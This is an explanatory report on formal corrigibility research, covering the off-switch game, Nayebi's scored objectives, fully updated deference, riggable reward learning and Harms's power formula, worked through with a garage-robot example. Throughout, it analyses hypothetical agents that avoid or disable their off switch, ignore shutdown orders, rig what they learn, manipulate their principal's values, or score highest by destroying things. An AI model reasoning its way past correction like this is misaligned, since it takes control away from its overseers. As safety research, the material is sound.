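The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so it still maximises a single number. If it avoids the impossibility result, that must be because of what the five scores measure. Because the task reward is limited, the designers can calculate weights that are always high enough. If the limit B is 30 and the smallest side effect that matters lowers the caution score by 0.01, the weight on caution must be more than 2 × 30 / 0.01, or 6,000, times the weight on the task.

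Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round. With suitable weights, an optimal agent always asks for approval, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth, minimises its side effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. So far, the garage robot has worked until someone told it to stop, so it could gain by not hearing the order. Nayebi's robot instead asks before it does anything, including shutting the door, and in his model the human always answers.

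### What the error bounds guarantee

Real agents have to learn these scores, and they will make mistakes. Nayebi's second theorem limits the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes a harmful side effect in a single round:

P(failure) ≤ (control error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3)

The control error is how far the agent's total score falls short of the best possible. The model error is the largest gap between the learned score and the true one. The three Δs are safety margins, the amounts by which the weights exceed the minimum. If each margin is 10 and the bracket containing the errors equals 0.1, the chance of failure is at most 3 per cent.

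For a task of T rounds, later scores count for less by a factor γ per round. The chance of at least one failure is then at most:

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here ε is the control error plus 4/(1 − γ) times the model error. C is again a sum of three fractions, but each margin is first reduced by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the highest score possible in one round. The theorem requires every margin to exceed this amount. One margin is always smaller than the weight on caution, which is less than a quarter of that highest score, so γ must be below 1/9.

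An agent that meets this condition is very impatient. It values work in the next period at less than a ninth of work done now, and work in the period after that at less than an eighty-first, so the garage robot would hardly care about anything after the first period. Thornley considered this kind of impatience and warned that it would make an agent less useful.

The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.05, C = 0.3 and ε = 0.0001, the chance of failure is at most 1.3 per cent over three rounds and 25 per cent over four. Over five rounds the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

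Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the chance that his control meter, which runs from 0 to 1, ever rises above a level λ. If none of the other failures occurs, this chance is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)), where T is the number of rounds. For a level of 0.9 over three rounds, the bound is 87 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the task gets longer.

His guarantee that the human benefits overall requires g to be at least B, where g is the lowest expected task utility in any safe situation. He describes g as a total over time, but his formula defines it for one round, in which the utility can't exceed B. Under that formula, the guarantee applies only if every safe round yields the maximum utility and the agent makes no errors.

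### Checking an agent that someone has altered

These theorems assume that the agent keeps its five objectives and passes them on to every agent it creates. Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites these objectives. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate his definition of corrigibility. For any computer program, he constructs an agent that violates the definition if the program halts and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that worked for every agent could therefore determine whether any program halts, which has long been known to be impossible.

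This rules out a universal test over unlimited time, but designers can still prove things about a particular agent. Nayebi also argues that if inspectors check only a limited number of steps, a randomised test can verify the agent's behaviour in a reasonable time without revealing its internal workings. A three-period job in a garage would be well within that limit. However, an agent that misbehaves only after the checked steps would still pass.

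### What the agent would have to measure

One version of the paper calls the framework the "first implementable framework for corrigibility". In the version for a 2026 workshop, Nayebi claims the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The single-round theorem gives a formal solution for that game if the scores are accurate. The claim is harder to accept for longer tasks, and most of the difficulty remains in making the scores accurate.

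According to the summaries of both versions, the guarantees still hold if the agent learns each score to within a small mean-squared error, which is an average over many cases. But the theorems require a limit on the largest error in any case. A robot could have a low average error because it scores almost every situation correctly, and still be badly wrong about the one in which the garage door is shut.

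To score access to the switch, the robot has to know that a closed door can block the owner's voice. It loses points for improving that access as well as for reducing it, because the score measures only the size of the change. A robot with a broken microphone would lose points for repairing it, although Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to repair safety measures.

The score also depends on what the result of the robot's action is compared with. In one version, Nayebi compares it with the world exactly as it was before the action, so the robot can lose points when the owner's remote control runs out of battery. Nayebi's workshop version compares it with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This avoids penalizing the robot for changes it didn't cause, but it requires predicting what everyone else would have done.

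For language models, Nayebi suggests existing measures, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness and distances between a model's internal states for side effects. He acknowledges that these work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, but that agents that use tools for hours will need richer data.

Even a perfect measure of truthfulness would give the agent full marks for saying nothing, or for making a true statement that misleads. The garage robot could truthfully tell the owner that most of the boxes contain old newspapers, then ask for permission to throw the boxes away. He might well agree, not knowing that one of them holds his mother's letters.

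## Letting the agent learn what the principal wants

Nayebi's robot asks permission because its scores reward asking. A robot could also have reason to ask without such a reward, if it tries to maximise its owner's utility but doesn't know exactly what he wants. It then has to infer his values from what he says and does, and his reaching for the off button is evidence that it has misjudged them.

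### Why deferring is never worse

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into the game that Nayebi later built on. A robot is considering one action, which has utility U for a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth U.
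2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, by telling the human what it plans to do and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

The robot's payoff is always the same as the human's. Suppose the human chooses correctly, allowing the action if U is positive and switching the robot off if U is negative. The robot's expected utilities are then:

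- Acting: E[U]
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the other two values, so deferring is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

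Δ = the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)]

This works only because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would be worth something between U and 0, so the robot could always do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. The garage robot has so far treated its owner's requests much like lightning, because it assigned them a probability but learned nothing from them about the value of its work. A robot in the off-switch game needs no compensation for being switched off, because it concludes that its action would have done harm.

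### What earlier commands do to the robot's doubts

The following example is this report's own. The garage robot has reached a stack of boxes. Clearing them is worth 20 to the owner if they contain rubbish and −20 if they contain his mother's things. He knows what is in them, but the robot thinks both are equally likely. It can defer by leaving the door open so that he can stop it, or act by shutting the door and clearing the boxes.

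Deferring is worth 10, because half the time the robot gains 20 and otherwise the owner stops it. Acting is worth 0. Now suppose the owner had earlier told the robot to clear out everything at the back, and the robot infers that the boxes are 95 per cent likely to contain rubbish. Deferring is then worth 19 and acting 18, so the command has reduced the advantage of deferring from 10 to 1. If the open door also lets in cold air, a loss of 2 for the owner, deferring is worth only 17, less than acting, and the robot shuts the door.

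Several weaker commands can have the same effect. Suppose he gives a series of independent instructions, each four times as likely if the boxes contain rubbish:

| Commands heard | Probability of rubbish | Act | Defer at no cost | Defer at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 80% | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 17.6 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 19.4 | 19.7 | 17.7 |

If deferring lowers the payoff by 2, the robot leaves the door open after one command and shuts it after two. If its probabilities are right, this decision is good for the owner on average. But because he gave clear instructions, he can no longer stop the robot in the 5.9 per cent of cases where the boxes contain his mother's things.

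An owner who makes mistakes has the same effect. If he gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth exactly what the last column shows, even if the open door costs nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is:

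Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as U rises. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns more, σ² shrinks, and the first term's advantage over the second shrinks too unless the human also overrules the robot less often.

Later work changes the game's assumptions about the human and the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli and colleagues, criticises the 2017 version for modelling an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. In their version, a human with limited reasoning ability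 sends the robot messages about her preferences. They prove that this robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility, so a learned model that outputs a single best estimate isn't enough.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order from a human in each of many rounds and decides whether to carry it out or do something else. They prove that if the human always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys, however much it has learned. If the human sometimes errs, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeys less and less as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. Learning therefore needs another condition to end obedience, such as human error or, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in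 *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note from work by Freedman and Gleave, human feedback that isn't free. Both conditions are normal when someone supervises a long task.

Designers could try to keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the robot's reason to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead models an agent that moves through many states and learns from rewards when to ask for oversight and when to act alone. The agent's deference depends on those rewards rather than on uncertainty.

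### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot's readiness to defer also depends on which human preferences its model can represent. Suppose the designers of the garage robot taught it that people value furniture only for its resale price. It would then be certain that throwing out a worn armchair was good, and it would treat the owner's objection as a mistake. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys less than it should. If no preferences the model can represent would make an order the best action, the robot won't obey even the first time. Adding irrelevant features makes it more obedient, so they recommend including too many features rather than too few.

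A single programming error can also defeat the off switch. In Carey's games with a sign error, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and gives an order. The error turns the −50 into 54, so a faulty robot always values the risky action at 2 or more and takes it whatever the human orders.

Adding an order to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects 0 from shutting down and 2 or 54 from carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey that order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. But the robot will take a route without an off switch if one leads to the same outcome. The garage robot originally behaved the same way, except that the faulty robot believes it is serving its owner.

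Carey adds that a wrong prior, meaning the probabilities the robot starts with, would cause the same problems. He doesn't work through a case, but an extreme one would be a robot that starts out certain that the boxes contain rubbish. It would remain certain however much the owner shouted.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for faulty models. The robot follows orders for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts them. If it predicts them poorly, the robot defers from then on. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It sees the human choose what looks like the same action every time, predicts this perfectly and passes the check, then carries out the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

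These examples don't contradict the theorems, which assume a correct model. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when part of the system has gone wrong in a way they didn't foresee. He would prefer a small, separately verified module that can override the robot, and a slight incentive for the robot to keep that module, but he leaves open how to build one.

### Fully updated deference

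A robot with a good model may still have a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can expect to learn what it needs without the human's help. *Problem of fully updated deference*, another Arbital entry, develops this argument. Its example is an AI that considers three utility functions, one of which is correct. The AI believes that people know which one is correct and will pursue it fairly well if they switch the AI off. If its only alternatives are to guess or to pursue an average of the three, it may prefer to be switched off.

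But the AI could also stay on, watch people until it has worked out which utility function is correct, and then pursue that one itself. If it is better than people at getting results, this is the best option. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain.

The garage robot shows why the timing matters. It again thinks that rubbish and heirlooms are equally likely, and keeping the door open lowers the payoff by 2, so deferring is worth 8. Suppose it can instead shut the door, read the papers in the boxes, and clear the boxes only if it concludes that they contain rubbish. If its conclusion is right 95 per cent of the time, this plan is worth 9, so the robot shuts the door before it has learned anything. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, the human's choice is the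 only source of information about U. They acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

If asking the owner carried no penalty and the answers were always right, deferring would be worth 10 and the robot would leave the door open. The argument therefore works only if asking carries a penalty, people can make mistakes, or the AI can do more with what it learns than people could after switching it off. The last condition is a reasonable assumption for the very capable systems that Arbital's entry discusses.

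The entry considers two ways to prevent this. First, designers could make the AI believe that human behaviour is no evidence of which utility function is correct. But the AI was willing to be switched off because it expected people to pursue the correct one, and if they do, it can learn which one that is from their behaviour. If what they do is only fairly good under all three, the AI can probably find something better under all three. Second, designers could make the AI uncertain about something that no observation can settle. It would then learn everything else and pursue the average of the remaining utility functions, as though it had a single fixed one.

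This matters only if the AI might learn the wrong values. If its designers have given it a way of learning that leads to the wrong values, it will resist their attempts to change how it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which presents the argument as a reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. People's attempts to switch it off can teach it about colours, but not about whether they want paperclips.

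According to Arbital's entry, the AI would have to believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after accounting for people's objections. The entry suggests that unusual decision theories might allow such a belief, but doesn't offer a design.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. That is unlikely in the middle of a task, when the robot has seen inside the boxes and the owner hasn't. Garber and colleagues therefore let each side observe only part of the situation. They keep the other favourable assumptions: the human is rational, feedback carries no penalty, both sides have the same payoff and there is only one round.

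In the main example, an assistant has code that would delete files on a human's computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Computer | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
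| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, because the human can then infer that the code is new whenever it asks. This raises the average to 1.75. In the best joint plan, the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though she never makes a mistake.

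Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Partial improvements in her knowledge or their communication can make it defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also move it from always asking to almost never asking.

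The human benefits from all of this by the game's measure. Garber and colleagues point out that this measure may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case she might have wanted the chance to refuse. They leave longer interactions to future work.

### Steering the lesson

The garage robot that reads the papers behind a closed door is trying to find out what the owner wants. A robot whose score depends on what it learns may instead steer its learning toward the conclusion that he wants something easy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that select the values they will come to have. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this kind of steering.

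In one example, a child asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while being a doctor is hard and earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it asks the mother, and so chooses its own reward function without learning anything.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over all the answers it might get. This must hold from every point in the process. The child's process is riggable, because asking the mother leads to the banker's reward function and asking the father leads to the doctor's.

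A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function R depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment and h for everything the agent has done and observed, this means that:

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable. The child's beliefs about its parents determine which properties its process has:

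| What the child believes | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the second case, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the average toward banking. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines its career. A chess example shows that this kind of influence can be harmful. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black and rewards it for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Both reward functions remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent switches because losing on purpose is easier than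 winning.

Riggable learning can also make an agent waste reward. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, the child still asks her, because it gets 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Asking the father and then doing the same work would have given more reward under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind.

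In one of their experiments, an agent on a small grid can walk to some money, to a stethoscope or to either parent. It knows that both parents will say "doctor". Until it asks, it scores itself by the average of the two reward functions, so it goes for the money without asking. This scores 4.9 by the average but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. The garage robot would be doing the same if it shut the door because it knew the owner was about to tell it to stop.

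Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward function on what would have happened under some fixed policy. They compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. An agent told to follow what someone will write there in an hour can write it itself. An agent told to follow what someone wrote an hour ago can't change it, and neither can one told to follow what people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. On the grid, an agent told to follow what the mother would have said goes directly to the stethoscope, because it already knows her answer and gains nothing by avoiding her.

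This removes the incentive to avoid bad news but makes later corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while the agent is running will be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. If the garage robot follows only what the owner wanted when he gave the first command, it can't gain by manipulating him afterwards. But it also has no reason to stop if he changes his mind halfway through the job, unless the designers have specified that a later request should count.

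## Scoring how far outcomes follow one command

A garage robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted could tidy the garage and save his mother's letters without ever listening to him. Max Harms would call this owner powerless, because nothing he said would make any difference. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the 2015 paper on corrigibility. In a series of essays published in 2024, he proposes that an agent's only goal should be to keep its principal in control, and he tries to write this goal as a formula.

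### Control as the only goal

*0. CAST*, the overview of the series, describes corrigibility as the one simple idea behind obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be shut down. Harms therefore thinks it was a mistake to study the shutdown button by itself. He compares this to building an animal by growing each organ separately and stitching them together. An agent that is merely indifferent to its button has no reason to repair the button when it breaks, or to tell its principal anything useful. It might release a bioweapon that kills everybody, because people can interfere with its plans without pressing the button.

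*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) argues that an agent whose only goal is to let its principal correct it would still do other work when told to, because giving orders is one of the ways the principal corrects it. In the paper's example, the principal tells the agent to draw some cats. The agent draws them because ignoring even one order would take away some of the principal's control. A foolish agent might miss this and reason that pictures of cats have nothing to do with its goal.

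### What the power score compares

Harms represents the world as four variables, with arrows for what affects what:

- The values, v, are what the principal wants. They assign a number to every possible outcome.
- The action, a, is what the principal deliberately does, such as giving an order.
- The domain, d, is the part of the world whose outcome is in question, such as what the principal eats.
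- The environment, x, is everything that can affect the principal's values, from genes to brainwashing. It also affects the other two variables, and it includes the agent.

The values affect the action, and the action affects the domain. The values can also affect the domain directly, for example if a servant reads the principal's face. Harms assumes that no environment makes any set of values or any action impossible.

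An early version of his score compared what the principal gets by acting with what she gets by doing nothing. He gave it up because of a case in which an AI watches a woman's body language and works out what she wants. As soon as she does anything, the AI rearranges the universe to suit her. Compared with doing nothing, her action seems to have achieved a great deal, even though any other action would have had the same result.

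To exclude this case, the later version introduces a second set of values, v′, chosen at random from a fixed distribution Q. For an environment x and values v, the local power is:

local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

In the first average, the principal acts on her own values, v, but everything that would respond directly to her values responds to v′ instead. In the second, she acts on v′ as well. Both averages measure how good the outcome is according to v. They differ only in which values guide her action, so the score measures how much better off she is because she acts on her own values.

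### Queen Alice's meals

Harms's example is Queen Alice, whose servants bring her pizza, cake or broccoli. She values these at 80, 10 and −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. For the random values, Q assigns each dish a whole number from −100 to 100, with every number equally likely.

Suppose the servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two dishes 15 per cent. She then gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.1775, for an average of 44.5. If she ordered according to random values, all three dishes would be equally likely, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3. Her local power is the difference, about 31.

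| What the servants do | Average if she acts on her own values | Average if she acts on random values | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her order and bring the dish that her body language shows she likes best | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Make her order pizza, then bring it | 80 | 80 | 0 |

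The servants in the third row bring the real Alice pizza every day, which she values at 80. The score is still 0, because they would bring the same dish whatever she ordered. In the formula, they respond to the random values in both averages, so her own order changes nothing.

The last row comes from a reader who asked Harms why an AI wouldn't leave Alice's values alone and get her to ask for something easy, since some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. Harms replied that if she asks for pizza whatever she values, her values no longer affect her orders, and her power is 0. Under this score, the agent gains no more by getting the principal to issue a convenient command than by ignoring the command she gives.

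The full power score is the average of Alice's local power across all the values she might have had, weighted by Q, so it doesn't depend on what she actually likes. The score is 23.5 with the unreliable servants and 42.7 with the reliable ones.

### Why the random values come from a fixed distribution

Harms rejects choosing the random values according to how likely Alice is to have them, because the agent could then raise its score by changing the probabilities. Suppose the servants always follow orders, and there is a 90 per cent chance that Alice has the values above. The random values would then usually match her own, so swapping them in would usually make no difference, and her local power would be only about 5.7. An AI could raise it to 56.7 by making her tastes as random as possible, which Harms calls "a really bad idea".

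If the designers fix Q in advance, nothing the agent does to Alice can change it. Harms wants Q to give more weight to simple values than to complicated ones, because there are usually infinitely many possible values and they can't all be equally likely. He admits this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Empowerment and the similarity factor

The power score describes a situation. To judge an agent's policy, π, Harms compares the situations it leads to with those that would follow if the agent did nothing, which he calls the null policy, π0:

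empowerment(π) = expected power under π − expected power under π0

An AI that turned Alice's unreliable servants into reliable ones would have an empowerment of 42.7 − 23.5, or 19.2.

Because Q is fixed, the agent gains nothing by changing Alice's values for its own sake. But nothing stops it from doing so either, and it would reshape her values completely if this made her orders more effective. Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a similarity factor:

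corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π0))

P(V | π) gives the real probability of each set of values if the agent follows π. The factor equals 1 if these probabilities are the same as if the agent had done nothing, and it falls toward 0 as the two distributions grow further apart. Harms suggests exp(−D) as one measure, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

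For example, suppose that Alice has a 90 per cent chance of remaining a pizza lover if the AI does nothing and a 10 per cent chance of coming to prefer broccoli. If the AI makes the two preferences equally likely, the factor is 0.6. The AI would then need an empowerment of 32 to match the 19.2 it could score by leaving her tastes alone. So the factor lowers the AI's score for changing her values but doesn't rule out changing them.

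In an earlier sketch, Harms awarded 100 points for following the principal's commands and deducted 200 for manipulation. But almost any action has a tiny chance of changing what somebody wants, so an agent under that rule could lose 200 points for nearly everything it did. He chose to multiply the two measures because he saw no obvious way to decide how many units of empowerment a given change in values should be worth.

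*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary of the series, describes the result as empowerment times low impact. "Low impact" is too broad a name for the second factor, which covers only the agent's effect on what the principal values, so an agent could flatten a forest without lowering that factor.

### What the similarity factor forbids

Harms knew the factor was too crude. It penalizes an AI for discussing the history of philosophy with its principal, since the discussion might change her mind. Worse, if the AI has already influenced her, the factor gives it a reason to brainwash her into forgetting what she learned.

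One reader pointed out that the factor also prevents the AI from protecting its principal against other people. Suppose a propagandist would have changed Alice's values if the AI had done nothing. If the AI protects her, her values differ from what they would have been, which lowers the AI's score, perhaps even if she asked for protection. The reader also objected, more broadly, that corrigibility is attractive partly because designers don't have to work out what people value, but a ban on manipulating values seems to require them to. The reader saw essentially no progress on this problem over the years.

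Harms agreed with the first objection and strengthened it. The AI couldn't even let Alice use a tool it had built, such as a fortress, to keep the propagandist out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on his behalf to make her values match what they would have become.

He thinks the problem would be smaller if the comparison covered only a moment of inaction. He imagines an AI that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of doing nothing for that minute. The AI would compare Alice's values with what they would be if it had just done nothing for a minute. Those would be roughly the values she has now, so the AI could build her the fortress when she asked for it.

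On the broader complaint, Harms conceded that an agent following his formula would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disturbing them. He still considers it an advantage that programmers needn't supply that understanding in advance. This does distinguish his proposal from designs in which programmers write the values down, but the agent must still learn to tell persuasion from manipulation, and the formula doesn't help it do so.

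### Obeying one request to stop

Harms tests the formula on the three-step model from 2015. We can replace his agent with the garage robot. Suppose the owner wants the robot either to stop or to work, and the two are equally likely under Q. The action he wants is worth 100 to him, and the other is worth 0. He always says which he wants, and then the robot decides what to do.

If the robot obeys, acting on his own values always gets him 100. Acting on random values would get him 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 50 on average. His power is the difference, 50. If the robot shuts the door and keeps working no matter what he says, both averages are 50 and his power is 0. It is also 0 if the robot frightens him into saying "stop" whatever he wants, or hears his command and ignores it. So in this example the score rules out blocking, causing and ignoring a request, without anyone having to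 calculate what the unfinished work is worth.

The robot also has no reason to switch itself off early. The score covers every value the owner might have had, even if the robot is almost certain that he wants it off, and a robot that is already off can't respond to an order to work. It does best to protect his ability to choose, help him say clearly what he wants, and stop if he then tells it to.

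Harms calls this almost a victory. Before the request arrives, the robot has only been preparing to receive an order, so its behavior can't show whether it would let the owner interrupt a job. To cover that case, the formula needs more than one round of commands.

He also listed other gaps. The formula doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave safely if its picture of the world is wrong. It has no separate term for warning the principal about something he didn't foresee, and it doesn't specify what the agent should do if it believes the principal is dead.

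### A reward for ruin

In 2024 Harms argued that the agent's response would depend only on the principal's action, and that seeing the principal's values as well would make no difference. In 2025, while working through a toy problem for a reader, he found that this was wrong, because an agent that can tell what its principal wants can get a higher score by doing something terrible.

To show this, he assumes that the principal's actions reveal exactly which values guided them, and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Let f(w, c) be the outcome that the AI chooses when it sees that the principal has values w and hears a command that expresses values c. The power score becomes:

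power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Both v and v′ come from Q. If they are the same, the two terms cancel out, whatever the AI does. If they differ, the command in the first term doesn't match the values that the AI sees, and the AI raises this term by obeying the command. In the second term, the command and the values do match, and because the formula subtracts this term, the AI gains by making the outcome as bad as possible.

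So the AI scores best if it obeys when the command and the values differ, and causes a terrible outcome when they agree. It can't choose an outcome specifically for how bad it is according to v, because in the second term it sees only v′. But it can choose one that is terrible according to most of the values in Q.

Suppose the robot can also burn down the garage, an outcome worth −100 whatever the owner wants. It does so if the owner's words match his wishes, and obeys him otherwise. The difference is 0 when v and v′ are the same and 100 − (−100) = 200 when they are not. The average is 100, twice the score for obedience.

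The formula draws the owner's words and wishes separately, so they differ half the time. In real life they nearly always agree, so the real robot would burn down the garage almost every time he spoke. The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because the fire doesn't have to change what he values. Harms expects that a powerful AI maximising this score would make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as it could into garbage.

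The error comes from the minus sign, as it did in the 2015 compensation formula. Harms subtracted the second term so that a powerless person would score zero. He now recommends extreme caution with any minus sign in front of a term that represents human values.

Harms had noticed a milder form of the problem in 2024. Suppose that when the owner says "stop", the robot stops and also smashes his tools. If the owner wanted it to stop, he doesn't mind the damage and still values the outcome at 100. If he had wanted it to work, he would have valued the same outcome at −100. The robot's score rises from 50 to 75 because giving the wrong command now leaves the owner worse off. The robot can raise its score this way without knowing what the owner wants. At the time, Harms described this only as somewhat worrying and in need of more thought.

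### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term and maximise only the first average. In the garage example, obeying then scores 100, and burning the garage down whenever the command matches what the person wants scores 0.

But without the subtraction, the agent may favour outcomes that suit most values over those the principal asks for. Suppose the robot could seize the neighbours' garages, which is worth 90 to the owner whichever of the two things he wants. The owner mumbles, so the robot hears him correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Obeying scores 80 and seizing the garages scores 90, so the robot seizes them. Under the original formula, seizing them would score 0, because the robot would do it whatever the owner said, while obeying would still score 30.

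In the larger version of this that Harms has in mind, an AI with ambiguous instructions might gather power, which is useful for most goals, until somebody clears up the ambiguity. The AI would still have some reason to help its principal speak clearly, since a perfectly clear command is worth 100 in the garage example. A reader suggested replacing Q with a learned estimate of the short-term goals a person might have. That could make the agent's guesses more sensible, but the agent would still be rewarded for acting on a good guess when it couldn't make out the command.

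Harms's other repair keeps the subtraction but adds a third set of values, v*, also drawn from Q. In the subtracted term, the principal acts on v′ while the agent sees v*. The principal's words then match the values the agent sees equally often in both terms, so the agent gains nothing by treating a match as a signal to do harm.

| What the robot does | Original power score | Without the subtracted term | With a third set of values |
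|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Works whatever the owner says | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Obeys, but smashes his tools when told to stop | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| Burns down the garage if his words match his wishes, and otherwise obeys | 100 | 0 | 25 |

The third set of values removes the reward for arson but leaves the reward for smashing tools. Harms's own complaints are that this version is even more complicated, still has a minus sign, and doesn't clearly express what it means to have power. Designers also can't simply assume that the agent is unable to see what its principal wants. If it actually can, a policy chosen under that assumption may do anything, so designers would have to teach the agent to ignore what it sees.

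### Discarding the formula

Harms abandoned the formula and kept it only as a cautionary tale. He had warned from the start that it was "assuredly wrong", but nobody seems to have noticed this particular error before he did. As far as he knows, no other researcher at his institute had seriously checked the mathematics.

Harms still thinks that control by the principal is the best single goal to give a very capable AI. A few months before he published the flaw, he and Potham set out a programme that mostly doesn't depend on the formula. They suggest training language models on examples of corrigible behaviour, on people's judgements about it, and on attempts to provoke the opposite. One of their methods does need a formula, because it rewards simulated agents according to a mathematical measure of corrigibility, for which they cite Harms's 2024 work.

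Even then, Harms advised against putting his formula at the centre of any training process. Applying it exactly would take far too much computation, so designers would have to approximate it, and he trusted people to spot a subtle failure in a concrete case more than he trusted an approximate equation to prevent one. If the garage robot had learned from examples, someone could have reviewed the case where it burns down the garage and marked it as wrong.

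## Extending the command score to many timesteps

Harms extends the power score so that the principal can act many times, because a principal may need to give one order to start a task and another to stop it. In his example, the principal tells an AI to make paperclips and later tells it to shut down.

### A score for every moment

The one-step version has a single variable for what the principal wants, but people's wishes change. Because the values come before the action, nothing the agent does after the principal starts to act can affect them. The model therefore cannot represent a robot that gradually changes its owner's opinions over an afternoon.

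Harms gives each timestep t its own values, V_t, its own action and its own environment. The agent acts within these environments, which also carry effects from one timestep to the next. For example, what the owner wants now affects his brain state, which affects what he wants an hour later. All the timesteps share one domain, because people can care about the future and even the past.

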